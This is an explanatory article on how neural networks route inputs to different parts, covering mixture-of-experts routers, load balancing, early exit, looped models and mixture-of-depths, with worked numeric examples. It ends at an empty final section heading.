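# Input-dependent routing and dynamic modularity in neural networks

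## What does it mean for a network to use different parts for different inputs?

Input-dependent routing means that the input to a neural network determines which parts of the network process it. Dynamic modularity is the broader idea that parts can work together as a group on one input and regroup on the next. Using different parts for different inputs is older than today's language models. In the survey *Dynamic Neural Networks*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2021) trace it back to ensembles of models, where a system ran only some of the models for a given input. Efficiency was one of the main attractions, since an easy input can be processed without running the whole network. Input dependence also appears in networks that weren't designed for it, where it is harder to see and measure.

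### Parameters stay, activations change

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional computation in neural networks*, write each step as y = f(x, w), where x is the step's input, y is its output, and w is its parameters, or weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. Typing a new question into a chatbot, for example, changes x but not w.

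Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model keeps a hidden state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output.

Attention brings in information from other tokens, which in a chatbot are the earlier ones. The feed-forward part, which most papers call the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

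An MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron has two lists of parameters, one for reading and one for writing. It compares the hidden state with its reading list, which gives a single number, passes that number through a fixed function, and multiplies its writing list by the result. The MLP's output is the sum over all its neurons. The multiplier is the neuron's activation, and it is new for every token. (Usage varies here: *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reserves "activation" for the single numbers in a hidden state, while research on neurons usually means the neuron's output.)

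A network has the same parameters for every input, but the input can affect which ones it uses, how much each contributes, and which tokens exchange information.

### Running, scaling and connecting

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small learned function, the router, scores the experts for each token and selects a few, and only those process the token. Other designs skip whole layers, or drop tokens that later layers do not need. Scardapane and colleagues group all of these under conditional computation. A dense network, by contrast, uses all its parameters on every input.

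A network can also run all its parts on every input and vary how much each one contributes. Some designs do this by giving each part a gate, a coefficient that depends on the input and multiplies the part's output. The older "soft" mixtures of experts worked this way, so they saved no computation. A neuron whose activation is zero is the limiting case, because the computer has still done the arithmetic but the neuron adds nothing.

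Attention varies the strength of the connections between tokens with the input. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens it can draw on and mixes in their information according to those weights. In "Anna phoned Maria because she", the model may draw mostly on "Anna" or mostly on "Maria" when it processes "she". The same parameters produce a different pattern of weights for a different sentence. Han, Huang and colleagues count this as dynamic computation too, because the network re-weights its inputs each time it runs.

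Variation in any of these numbers does not prove that the network depends on it. Li, Shang and Luo (2026) tested for this dependence in *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*. They recorded the coefficients that a trained model's gates produced for each input, disabled the mechanism that produced them, and reran the model with the coefficients swapped between inputs, shuffled between tokens, or replaced by fixed averages. In FeatureGate, a set of small models with a gate on every layer, the coefficients varied from input to input, but this variation added almost nothing: one fixed value per layer kept 98.7% of the advantage that the correct coefficients had over a single value for the whole network. In MUDDPythia, a public model of 1.4 billion parameters that mixes information across layers, swapping coefficients between inputs raised the prediction loss by 1.91 and shuffling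 them between tokens raised it by 2.96, so that model did rely on the match between coefficient and input. Neither model skipped any blocks, and FeatureGate was 30.8% slower than the plain version.

### A dense network with two neurons

Input dependence needs no router and no gate that anyone has labelled. It only needs a function with a flat part, such as ReLU, which returns a number unchanged if it is positive and returns zero otherwise. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) contains a compact example. The network has two inputs: a value v between −1 and 1, and a switch b that is either 0 or 1. With convenient numbers filled in, its two neurons are

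A = ReLU(v + 2b − 2)

B = ReLU(−v + 2b − 2)

and the output is A − B.

| b | v | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the switch is on, v reaches the output through neuron A if it is positive and through neuron B if it is negative. When the switch is off, both neurons output zero, so v does not reach the output. The parameters are identical in all four rows, and the computer does the same multiplications in each, so the network runs the same parts for every input. It uses different parts only in the sense that a different neuron affects the output in the first row than in the second, and neither does in the last two.

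Large dense networks also use different neurons for different inputs. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted non-zero activations in T5-Base, a ReLU language model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP. Before training, about half the neurons were active on a typical token, as expected from random weights. After training, the average was about 3%. These could have been the same few neurons every time, with the rest dead, so the researchers checked one layer on 409,600 tokens. Around 93.5% of its neurons were active on fewer than a tenth of the tokens, and every neuron was active at least once.

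Many current models use activation functions that are smoother than ReLU and rarely output exactly zero. (Li, You and colleagues replaced such a function with ReLU in their vision model to make zeros easier to count.) Neurons in a smooth network are active to varying degrees, so researchers have to choose a cut-off to decide which ones count as in use. Input dependence is therefore a matter of degree, and the degree depends partly on the cut-off.

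### Modules, ablation and overlap

A functional module is a set of neurons or weights that together perform an identifiable function, whether or not the architecture separates them from the rest of the network. This definition follows Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), who looked for the subset of weights responsible for a chosen task in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* A structural module, by contrast, is a cluster of neurons with many connections inside it and few leading out. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) cites evidence that even very sparse connections between clusters do not guarantee that the clusters perform separate functions. An expert in a mixture-of-experts layer is a structural module by construction, but it takes experiments to determine whether it is also a functional one.

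The usual experiment is ablation, which means switching off a part to see what the network can no longer do. A researcher can switch off a neuron by setting its activation to zero, setting it to its average over many inputs, or replacing it with the value it takes on some other input (resampling).

The choice of ablation method can reverse the conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small model two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing, because those values were nearly constant across questions. The neurons supplied a steady signal that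 the model's margin relied on, with no sign that the signal was specific to any one capital. The experiment used one small model and ten questions, though the pattern also appeared on ten held-out questions. Zero ablation alone can therefore mislead about what changes with the input.

The standard way to compare the sets of neurons that matter for two inputs or tasks is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. If neurons 4, 17, 23, 58 and 91 matter for addition and neurons 17, 23, 60, 91 and 102 for subtraction, the sets share three of seven distinct neurons, so the overlap is 3/7, or about 43%. This is lower than the share of each set that is common to both, three out of five, and the difference matters when reading published figures. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026)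 reports an average overlap of 12.9% between tasks of the same broad kind, such as two forms of social reasoning, and 3.0% between tasks of different kinds. For two sets of 100 neurons, 12.9% means about 23 in common, so roughly three quarters of each set is different. That is still far above chance, because the study took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.05%.

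The measure can be low even when a larger set contains all of a smaller one. If one task uses five neurons and another uses those five plus 45 more, the overlap is only 10%. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the number of shared members by the size of the smaller set, which gives 100% here.

### World models, planners and goals

These tools work on any part of a network. The parts that attract the most interest have names borrowed from the study of minds and robots, and each name needs a precise definition.

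A world model is an internal representation of the environment's state or dynamics that the network uses to choose its outputs. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a stricter definition that covers only the state, not the effects of actions. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, can read the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's internal activations. The model counts as learned only if the position is harder to read from the raw image. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a network has a world model, since a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly and few people would say it had a model of the game. The same read-out function has to work for every image, so a world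 model in this sense must keep a constant format even if the neurons behind it vary.

A planner is a part or process that evaluates future actions or outputs before the network commits to one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses two conditions that can be tested experimentally. The network must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must affect the words that come before. In the test sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. In the models that succeeded, suppressing the internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. In "The capital of Texas is", by contrast, a model may well represent "Austin" by the time it reaches "Texas", but it would write "is" in any case, so the representation fails the second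 condition. Neither condition requires the network to compare "accountant" with an alternative, so a network could meet both without containing a planner as defined above.

"Goal" is the most contested of the three terms. The working definition is an internal state that determines which outcomes the network's choices are directed at. Many researchers instead define goals by behaviour. On their view, a mouse has the goal of getting the cheese to the extent that "it is trying to get the cheese" predicts its moves. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, object that behaviour alone cannot distinguish an agent that lacks the goal from one that lacks the skill, and they examine internal states as well. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that neither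 behaviour nor internal states give an objective measure. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and probing its brain does not settle which, since someone still has to choose which description to probe for.

### One planner, many or none?

If the parts of a network that do the planning differ from one input to the next, how many planners does it have? Hanna and Ameisen's result raises this question. The features they found for "accountant" seem just to represent that word, and the network uses other features when a sentence is leading to a different word. One could say that the network has a single planner that works on a different word each time, that it has a separate planner for each word it can plan, or that "planning" describes what the network does rather than any part of it.

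Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, and found that the networks used few of the same weights for both sums. When they removed the weights needed for the first sum, accuracy on the second stayed at 94% or higher. Such a network has one addition module if modules are defined by their function, but two if they are defined by their weights.

The answer matters in practice because inspecting or editing a component requires being able to find it again on another input. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes to make an AI system safe by finding its internal search process and rewiring it to pursue a target we choose. One commenter doubted that trained systems would work mainly by search, and expected many domain-specific heuristics instead. The post's author replied that only the outermost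 call of the search needs rewiring. That reply helps only if the outermost call is the same across inputs, which requires a stated criterion for "the same".

Existing measurements do not make this a safe assumption. In a further experiment, Yavuz changed models' answers to riddles by overwriting 12 neurons. Overwriting the same 12 also worked on rewordings of a riddle, but had a much weaker effect on other riddles. Reuse also depends on the size of the part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the parts that matter for different examples of one task, and counts a part as reused if it recurs in at least half of them. Median reuse was 88.6% for large components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and 3.9% for single neurons.

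## How does a mixture-of-experts router choose?

The router in a mixture-of-experts layer explicitly selects which parts process each token, so they are easy to record, unlike in a dense layer. Mixtures of experts go back to work by Jacobs and colleagues in 1991. In most early versions, the mixture was the whole model. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, used a mixture as a layer inside a larger network and ran only a few of its experts for each word.

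Shazeer et al. (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, wanted to add parameters without adding much computation. In one set of tests, all their models did about the same amount of arithmetic per word and ran four experts at a time. The largest had 4,096 experts, and its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 24% lower than that of comparable models without a choice of experts. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, cut the number of experts per token to one. Their model, with 128 experts in every second feed-forward layer, reached a set level of quality in 62.8 hours, compared with 131.1 hours for T5-Large, a dense model, on the same hardware.

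### Scores, weights and a near tie

The usual design today is token choice, which selects experts separately for each token. Given a token's hidden state h, the layer takes four steps:

1. It computes a score for every expert. The router has one row of parameters per expert, as long as the hidden state. Multiplying row and hidden state position by position and adding up the products gives the score: sᵢ = wᵢ · h.
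2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest.
3. It converts the k scores into routing weights that are positive and sum to 1: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the selected experts. This conversion is called a softmax.
4. It runs the selected experts and adds up their weighted outputs: y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h). The result is then added to the hidden state, like the output of an ordinary MLP.

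A router with four experts, a hidden state of two numbers and k = 2 is small enough to work through by hand. The table gives its scores for two nearly identical hidden states.

| Expert | Router row | Score for (1.49, 1.51) | Score for (1.51, 1.49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.49 | 1.51 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.51 | 1.49 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −1.49 | −1.51 |

The router selects experts 3 and 2 for the first hidden state and experts 3 and 1 for the second. Both times, expert 3 has a routing weight of about 82% and the other expert about 18%. So a change of 0.02 in each number, roughly 1% of the length of the hidden state, replaces an expert that has 18% of the weight. The layer's output changes by about 0.18 times the difference between the outputs of experts 1 and 2 for this token, which is small if those outputs are similar.

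A near tie at the cutoff can change which expert is selected last, and that expert has the smallest weight. Since the weights of the k selected experts sum to 1, the smallest is at most 1/k, or 12.5% when eight experts are active. With k = 1, a swap replaces the only active expert. Shazeer and colleagues called the resulting jumps in output "theoretically scary discontinuities" but had not seen them cause problems in practice. Low numerical precision did cause training to fail when Fedus and colleagues trained a model entirely in a 16-bit number format. Doing only the router's calculations in 32 bits fixed this and kept the speed of the 16-bit version.

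The weights also give the router its training signal. Selection is all-or-nothing, so a slight change to a router row usually leaves the same experts selected, which provides no signal. But the change does alter the weights, so if the model's prediction would improve with more of expert 3 and less of expert 2, training adjusts the router rows accordingly. At k = 1, the weight provides no signal under the rule above, because the softmax of a single score is always 1. Fedus and colleagues therefore compute the softmax over all the experts before selecting one. In the example, that would give expert 3 a weight of 69%, which still changes when the router does.

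### Why routers collapse

Without intervention, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed this and described it as self-reinforcing. At the start of training, some experts have slightly higher scores by chance. They process more tokens, so they improve faster, and training then raises their scores further. The other experts receive few tokens and stay close to their random starting point. Scardapane and colleagues call this "expert starvation".

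A collapsed router leaves most of the layer's parameters unused. It also slows computation, because large models keep their experts on different chips, and the chips with idle experts have to wait for the busy ones.

Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the scores, so that an expert just below the cut-off was sometimes selected and trained. They also penalized unequal total weights across experts. Experts with equal total weights can still process different numbers of tokens, since one may receive a few tokens with large weights and another many with small ones. Shazeer and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for unequal numbers of tokens.

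### Balancing with a loss

Fedus and colleagues merged the two penalties into one. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how bad the model's predictions are. They added an auxiliary loss, a second term that measures imbalance:

auxiliary loss = α · N · Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave expert i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and perfect balance, every f and P is 1/4, and N · Σ fᵢ Pᵢ equals 1. If all tokens go to one expert with probability 1, it equals 4. If one expert processes 70% of the tokens at an average probability of 0.4, and the other three process 10% each at 0.2, it equals 1.36.

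The formula needs both quantities because fᵢ is a count, which training cannot adjust directly. Training can adjust Pᵢ, and the pressure on each Pᵢ is proportional to fᵢ. In the last example, the penalty pushes down the busy expert's probability seven times as hard as each other expert's.

This pressure is unrelated to predicting text, so it can make the predictions worse. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and found that 0.01 balanced the load quickly without interfering with training. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried values up to 0.01 on a different architecture and found that small values let the router collapse, while large ones clearly harmed the model. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), the harm arises when the push for balance conflicts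 with specialisation.

### Balancing with a bias

Wang, Gao and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, proposed a method that leaves the loss alone. Each expert has a bias bᵢ, a number that the layer adds to the expert's score for the selection only. The layer selects the k experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, and then computes the routing weights from sᵢ without the bias. After each batch (the group of tokens that the model processes in one training step), a simple rule updates the biases:

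new bᵢ = old bᵢ + u · sign(average load − load of expert i)

The load is the number of tokens that an expert processed, and u is a small step, usually 0.001. The update lowers an expert's bias by u if its load is above average and raises it by u if its load is below average.

In the four-expert example, suppose that expert 2 is overloaded and expert 1 underloaded for 11 batches in a row. If the biases start at zero and are added to the raw scores in the table, the hidden state (1.49, 1.51) then gives expert 1 a total of 1.501 and expert 2 a total of 1.499. The layer now selects expert 1 instead of expert 2, although neither the hidden state nor the router rows have changed. Expert 1's weight is still about 18%, because the bias isn't used to compute it.

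The researchers compared the two methods on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With the auxiliary loss, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72% more tokens than its equal share in the smaller model and 52% more in the larger one. With biases, the excess was 4% in both. Biases also improved perplexity by less than 1%, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one. The main argument for biases is therefore that they balance the load better without reducing quality.

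The two methods may also affect the router differently. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue that an auxiliary loss trains the router to ignore what the hidden states have in common. They did not find this pattern in models balanced by biases.

Neither method makes training fully stable. When DeepSeek trained its current models, the loss sometimes jumped suddenly. The company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says that the jumps always occurred with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that routing seemed to make these values worse. One fix was to select experts using a slightly older copy of the network's parameters and use the current copy for everything else. This made training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek switched it on only for a while after each jump. According to the report, it is still unclear why this works.

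### Smaller experts and shared experts

Early open models had a few large experts per layer. Mixtral, from Mistral AI, has eight and runs two for each token. According to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), large experts tend to learn the same common skills, and the router can only combine their knowledge in big blocks.

*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) splits each expert into several smaller ones and selects proportionally more of them, so the amount of computation stays the same. Sixteen experts with two active allow 120 different pairs. Splitting each expert into four gives 64 experts with eight active, which allows 4,426,165,368 different sets.

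The second change is the shared expert, which processes every token without any selection. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, shared experts are meant to hold the knowledge that all contexts need, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it. The layer's output becomes

y = Σ Eᵢ(h) over the shared experts + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h) over the selected routed experts.

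To keep the amount of computation constant, each shared expert replaces one active routed expert. With one shared expert, the layout of 64 has 63 routed experts, seven of them active. The first sum always uses the same parameters, so that part of the layer works like a dense network.

### When other tokens affect the choice

In the four steps above, the choice of experts for a token depends only on that token's hidden state, which depends on the text before it. This is not true of two common designs.

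One is a limit on how many tokens an expert can process. Some hardware needs to know the size of every calculation in advance, so Fedus and colleagues gave each expert a fixed capacity:

expert capacity = (tokens per batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 1,024 tokens, 128 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 10 tokens. If 14 tokens select the same expert, four of them are "dropped", meaning their hidden states go on to the next layer without that expert's contribution. A larger factor reduces the number of dropped tokens but wastes memory and computation on unused slots. In these experiments, the share of dropped tokens was typically below 1%.

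When each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens, whether a token is dropped depends on how many others in the batch selected the same expert. If a service with such limits batches several users' requests together, the same sentence could go through an expert on one occasion and skip it on another. Records of which parts of a network an input uses can therefore vary for reasons unrelated to the input.

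In the other design, expert choice, the layer ranks all the tokens for each expert and sends that expert the top c. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives c = kN/E as the setting that matches the computation of token choice, where N is here the number of tokens and E the number of experts. With four tokens, two experts and k = 1, c is 2. Suppose the scores are as follows.

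| Token | Score for expert 1 | Score for expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both experts process A and B, and neither processes C or D. The load is perfectly balanced without a loss or a bias, but the tokens get unequal amounts of computation. In practice, several experts often process the same token while other tokens get none, as *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) notes. This can be an advantage because the model can in effect spend more computation on some tokens than on others, as *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) points out. The review also notes that the method performs well.

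This method causes a problem when a model writes text from left to right. If D's score for expert 2 were 0.85 instead of 0.4, D would take A's place there. A comes first in the text, so its processing would depend on a token that the model is supposed to predict later. During training, the model can learn to pick up hints about later tokens from the routing, but those tokens don't exist yet when it writes new text. Wang, Gao and colleagues calculated that more than 50 bits of information per token could leak this way in a model with nine mixture layers, 16 experts and an average of two experts per token. 15 bits are enough to identify a token in their vocabulary of about 32,000.

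*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) uses token choice with load balancing because of the leak and the uneven treatment of tokens. Its routing is also "dropless", which means every token is processed no matter how many select the same expert. Under dropless token choice, other requests in the batch don't affect the selection. Rounding can still differ with batch size, and in a near tie that difference could change which expert is selected. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that produces bit-for-bit identical results whatever else is in the batch.

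### Routing in current open models

DeepSeek-V4 comes in two sizes. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Every block in both models has a mixture-of-experts layer, with 384 routed experts in Pro and 256 in Flash. For each token, every layer runs six of its routed experts plus one shared expert. The router is small. In Pro, it has 384 rows of 7,168 numbers, or about 2.8 million parameters per layer.

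These models balance the experts with biases adjusted in steps of 0.001, and add a very weak auxiliary loss (α = 0.0001) to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. They also pass each score s through a fixed function, √(log(1 + exp(s))), before selection. The function always rises with s, so it doesn't change the ranking of the experts by itself, but it can change which experts are selected because the biases are added afterwards.

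The first three layers use hash routing, in which a fixed formula, rather than a learned router, assigns experts to each item in the vocabulary. These layers send the word "bank" to the same experts whether the text is about rivers or money. Scardapane and colleagues mention a study that got surprisingly good results by assigning experts at random. A mixture layer evidently gets some of its benefit just from having more parameters, regardless of which tokens they process.

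(*DeepSeek-V4* also uses "expert" for something unrelated: separate models that the company trains for mathematics, coding and other fields, and then merges into one by further training.)

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 52 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion. It calls the architecture "granular", which suggests many small experts, but does not give the number of experts or the routing rule. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* lists 128 experts for the smaller model, four of which run per token. vLLM's guide to running the model, *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, says there is also one shared expert.

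Shared experts are common but not universal. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model from the generation before Qwen3.5, has 128 experts, runs eight of them per token and has no shared expert.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Active per token | Shared experts | Possible sets of routed experts per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
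| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 | 4.3 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 1 | 369 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 1.4 trillion |
| Mistral Small 4 | 128 | 4 | 1 | 10.7 million |

### A trillion sets, but not a trillion functions

The last column counts the ways to choose the active experts from the routed ones. For eight out of 128, this is 128! / (8! × 120!), or about 1.4 trillion. This count alone doesn't show that the layer contains 1.4 trillion different functions or that it puts together the right one for each token.

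The layer contains 128 experts, each with its own parameters. They don't exchange information while they run, and the layer only adds up their weighted outputs. Each expert belongs to about 89 billion of the possible sets of eight and computes the same function of the hidden state in all of them. Replacing a single expert in a set can produce 960 other sets, and as the worked example showed, such a swap may change little.

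Training could not have shaped each set of experts separately. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens and has 4.3 trillion possible sets per layer. Even if the tokens had been spread evenly, each set would have processed only about eight during training. When a set works well on new text, it does so because its experts were trained in other sets.

Many of the possible sets of experts may never be selected. The four-expert router has six possible pairs, but it never selects experts 1 and 2 together. Both would have to score at least as high as expert 3, whose score is the sum of theirs, so neither of the two numbers in the hidden state could be positive. Expert 4 would then score at least as high as expert 1. Experts 3 and 4 can't be selected together either, which leaves four pairs. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so the geometry is far less restrictive. But they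 don't fill the available space evenly, and similar hidden states tend to get similar experts. In DeepSeek-V4's first three layers, hash routing cannot produce more sets than there are vocabulary items, about 128,000.

The number of sets of experts can also be lower than the number of functions. As in a dense network, different neurons within an expert can be active for different tokens. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found in *RouterInterp* that the features that best predict an expert's selection usually belong to many unrelated topics. They suggest that one expert can apply separate transformations to different kinds of input. If so, two tokens could go through the same experts and still be processed differently.

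## What else can be switched or assembled for each input?

The mixture-of-experts layer is one version of a broader proposal, made by Bengio (2013) in *Deep Learning of Representations*, that some neurons should switch others off. Most neural networks use every parameter for every prediction. Bengio compared them unfavourably with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test rules out a whole branch, so a balanced tree with a million end points needs only about 20 tests. In a neural network, if a gating neuron outputs exactly zero, the computer can skip the neurons it controls, because their outputs would be multiplied by zero anyway.

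A tree follows one branch at a time, whereas Bengio's gates could be open in any combination, which makes them hard to train. Thirty gates have more than a billion on-off settings, too many to test them all and find the one that would have given the best prediction. Bengio suggested adding some randomness, so that the network sometimes uses a setting it would otherwise never use and can learn from the result. Shazeer and colleagues later added noise to their router for much the same reason.

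Scardapane and colleagues sort the designs by what the network leaves out. It can drop part of the input (say, the patches of plain blue sky in a photograph), run only part of a layer's width, as a mixture of experts does, or reduce its depth by skipping layers. A switch for depth takes one line:

y = σ · f(x) + (1 − σ) · x

Here f is the layer and σ is 1 or 0, depending on the input. When σ is 0, the hidden state passes through unchanged and the computer doesn't have to run f.

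### Early exit

A network with early exits has a small extra readout at one or more intermediate layers, which turns that layer's hidden state into a prediction. If the readout's confidence is above a threshold, the network outputs that prediction and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise, it continues to the next layer.

At every layer of a language model, attention uses stored information about earlier tokens (their "keys" and "values"). A token that exits at layer 14 of 28 has no keys or values for the upper 14 layers. A common fix is to compute the missing entries from the token's hidden state at the exit. *River-LLM* (2026) describes a way to produce them as a by-product of exiting. According to Kaplan's review of the field, the paper reports speedups of 1.71 to 2.16 times on mathematics and code.

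Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, measured how much the savings from early exit depend on the text. He put a readout halfway through a 1.5-billion-parameter model and set the exit threshold separately for each kind of text, so that 90% of the tokens that exited early were among the full model's likely choices. With these thresholds, 96% of tokens could exit early on arithmetic word problems, but only 8% could on explanations in Chinese.

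Early exit looks much worse on arithmetic when the answers are checked. Kaplan tested a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, on 60 problems. It solved all of them when it ran in full but only 12 with early exit at a threshold of 0.7, even though 87% of the tokens it produced by exiting early still counted as acceptable. A typical reply has about 200 tokens, and perhaps five contain the answer, so errors in those five barely change the average. The readout's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which tokens need the later layers.

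The time saved was also modest. On a laptop, early exit made the 7-billion-parameter model 1.12 to 1.35 times as fast. One reason is that the confidence test has to score the whole vocabulary, which takes as much computation as 2.4 layers.

### Repeating a step

A network can also vary its depth by running the same part several times. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied this to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward. They normally update the state once per item. Graves added a halting unit, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each update, and let the network repeat the update until these numbers added up to at least 0.99. An item might go like this:

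| Update | Halting unit | Running total | Weight in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The network stops after the third update, which gets the leftover weight so that the weights sum to 1. The result is the weighted average of all three states. Without a penalty, the network would keep updating for as long as possible, so Graves added a "ponder cost" to the training loss. This is the number of updates plus the leftover weight (3 + 0.2 = 3.2 here), multiplied by a penalty τ. The network's behaviour is sensitive to τ, and Graves knew of no good way to choose it in advance.

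One test was to decide whether the number of ones in a list is odd, a task called parity. Without the halting unit, a small network got almost 40% of lists wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. With the halting unit and a low enough penalty, the average error was below 5%, and the more successful networks took more steps for longer lists. On Wikipedia text, the extra steps hardly improved predictions. The network took more steps at spaces and punctuation, but no extra steps on ID numbers, which are hard to predict however much computation is used.

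Looped language models have revived this idea. They run one block of layers several times for each token, and a halting head, like Graves's unit, estimates when to stop. The best-known is Ouro, which has up to 2.6 billion parameters and makes four passes through the block. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, reports that it matches models of up to 12 billion parameters.

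Halting does not necessarily save computation. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained looped models with up to eight passes. In one model, the halting head predicted an average of 3.7 passes per token, but the tokens ran for an average of 7.8. The usual rule stops a token when the running total of its stopping probabilities reaches 90%. If the head puts 18% on the last pass, the total is only 82% before that pass, so the token runs all eight passes even when its predicted average is below four.

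A different training loss, with a strong penalty on late stops, reduced the number of passes to 2.8. But servers process many texts at once, and a batch runs until its slowest token has stopped, so a batch of 32 texts took 4.4 passes. At a threshold that kept the model's quality, Ouro's tokens skipped about a tenth of their passes, while a batch of 32 tokens skipped about 1%. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) points out that Ouro's released code skips none, because it runs all four passes and then selects which one to read the prediction from.

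Wu and colleagues also tested whether their head gave more passes to the tokens that needed them, by keeping the same numbers of passes but assigning them to tokens at random. In their smallest model, this removed about two fifths of its lead over a model that ran the same number of passes for every token. So matching depth to token mattered, but the full lead was only about 0.02 bits per byte of text.

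### Skipping a block and coming back

In a mixture of depths, a token can skip one block (attention plus MLP) and take part in a later one, whereas a token that exits early skips all remaining blocks. In *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024), a router gives each token a score before the block. The k tokens with the highest scores go through the block, and the rest pass around it unchanged. The score also multiplies the block's output, like a routing weight in a mixture of experts.

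The best version had a router at every other block, and each router let 256 of 2,048 tokens through. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so attention over an eighth of the tokens takes only a sixty-fourth of the comparisons. The total computation is fixed in advance, which suits the hardware, and only the choice of tokens depends on the text.

Skipping a block also affects other tokens, because later tokens cannot attend to the skipped token in that block. The router therefore has to learn which tokens later ones will need, as well as which predictions are easy.

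Picking the top k has the same drawback as expert-choice routing, since a token's selection depends on later tokens, which aren't available during text generation. The researchers therefore trained a small predictor to guess whether a token would be selected, using only that token's hidden state. The predictor was soon right more than 97% of the time, and relying on it reduced the model's performance only slightly.

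A model with 220 million parameters slightly outperformed a standard model of the same size, given the same training computation, and its training steps were more than 60% faster. Choosing tokens by random scores instead of learned ones made the results drastically worse. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) combines routing with loops, giving each token its own number of passes through a shared block. Random choice seems to do less harm there. The results labelled "rand", which apparently means that depths were assigned at random, show an average accuracy of 38.7% on a set of standard tests, compared with 39.5% for one of the learned routers.

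### Building a network from a question

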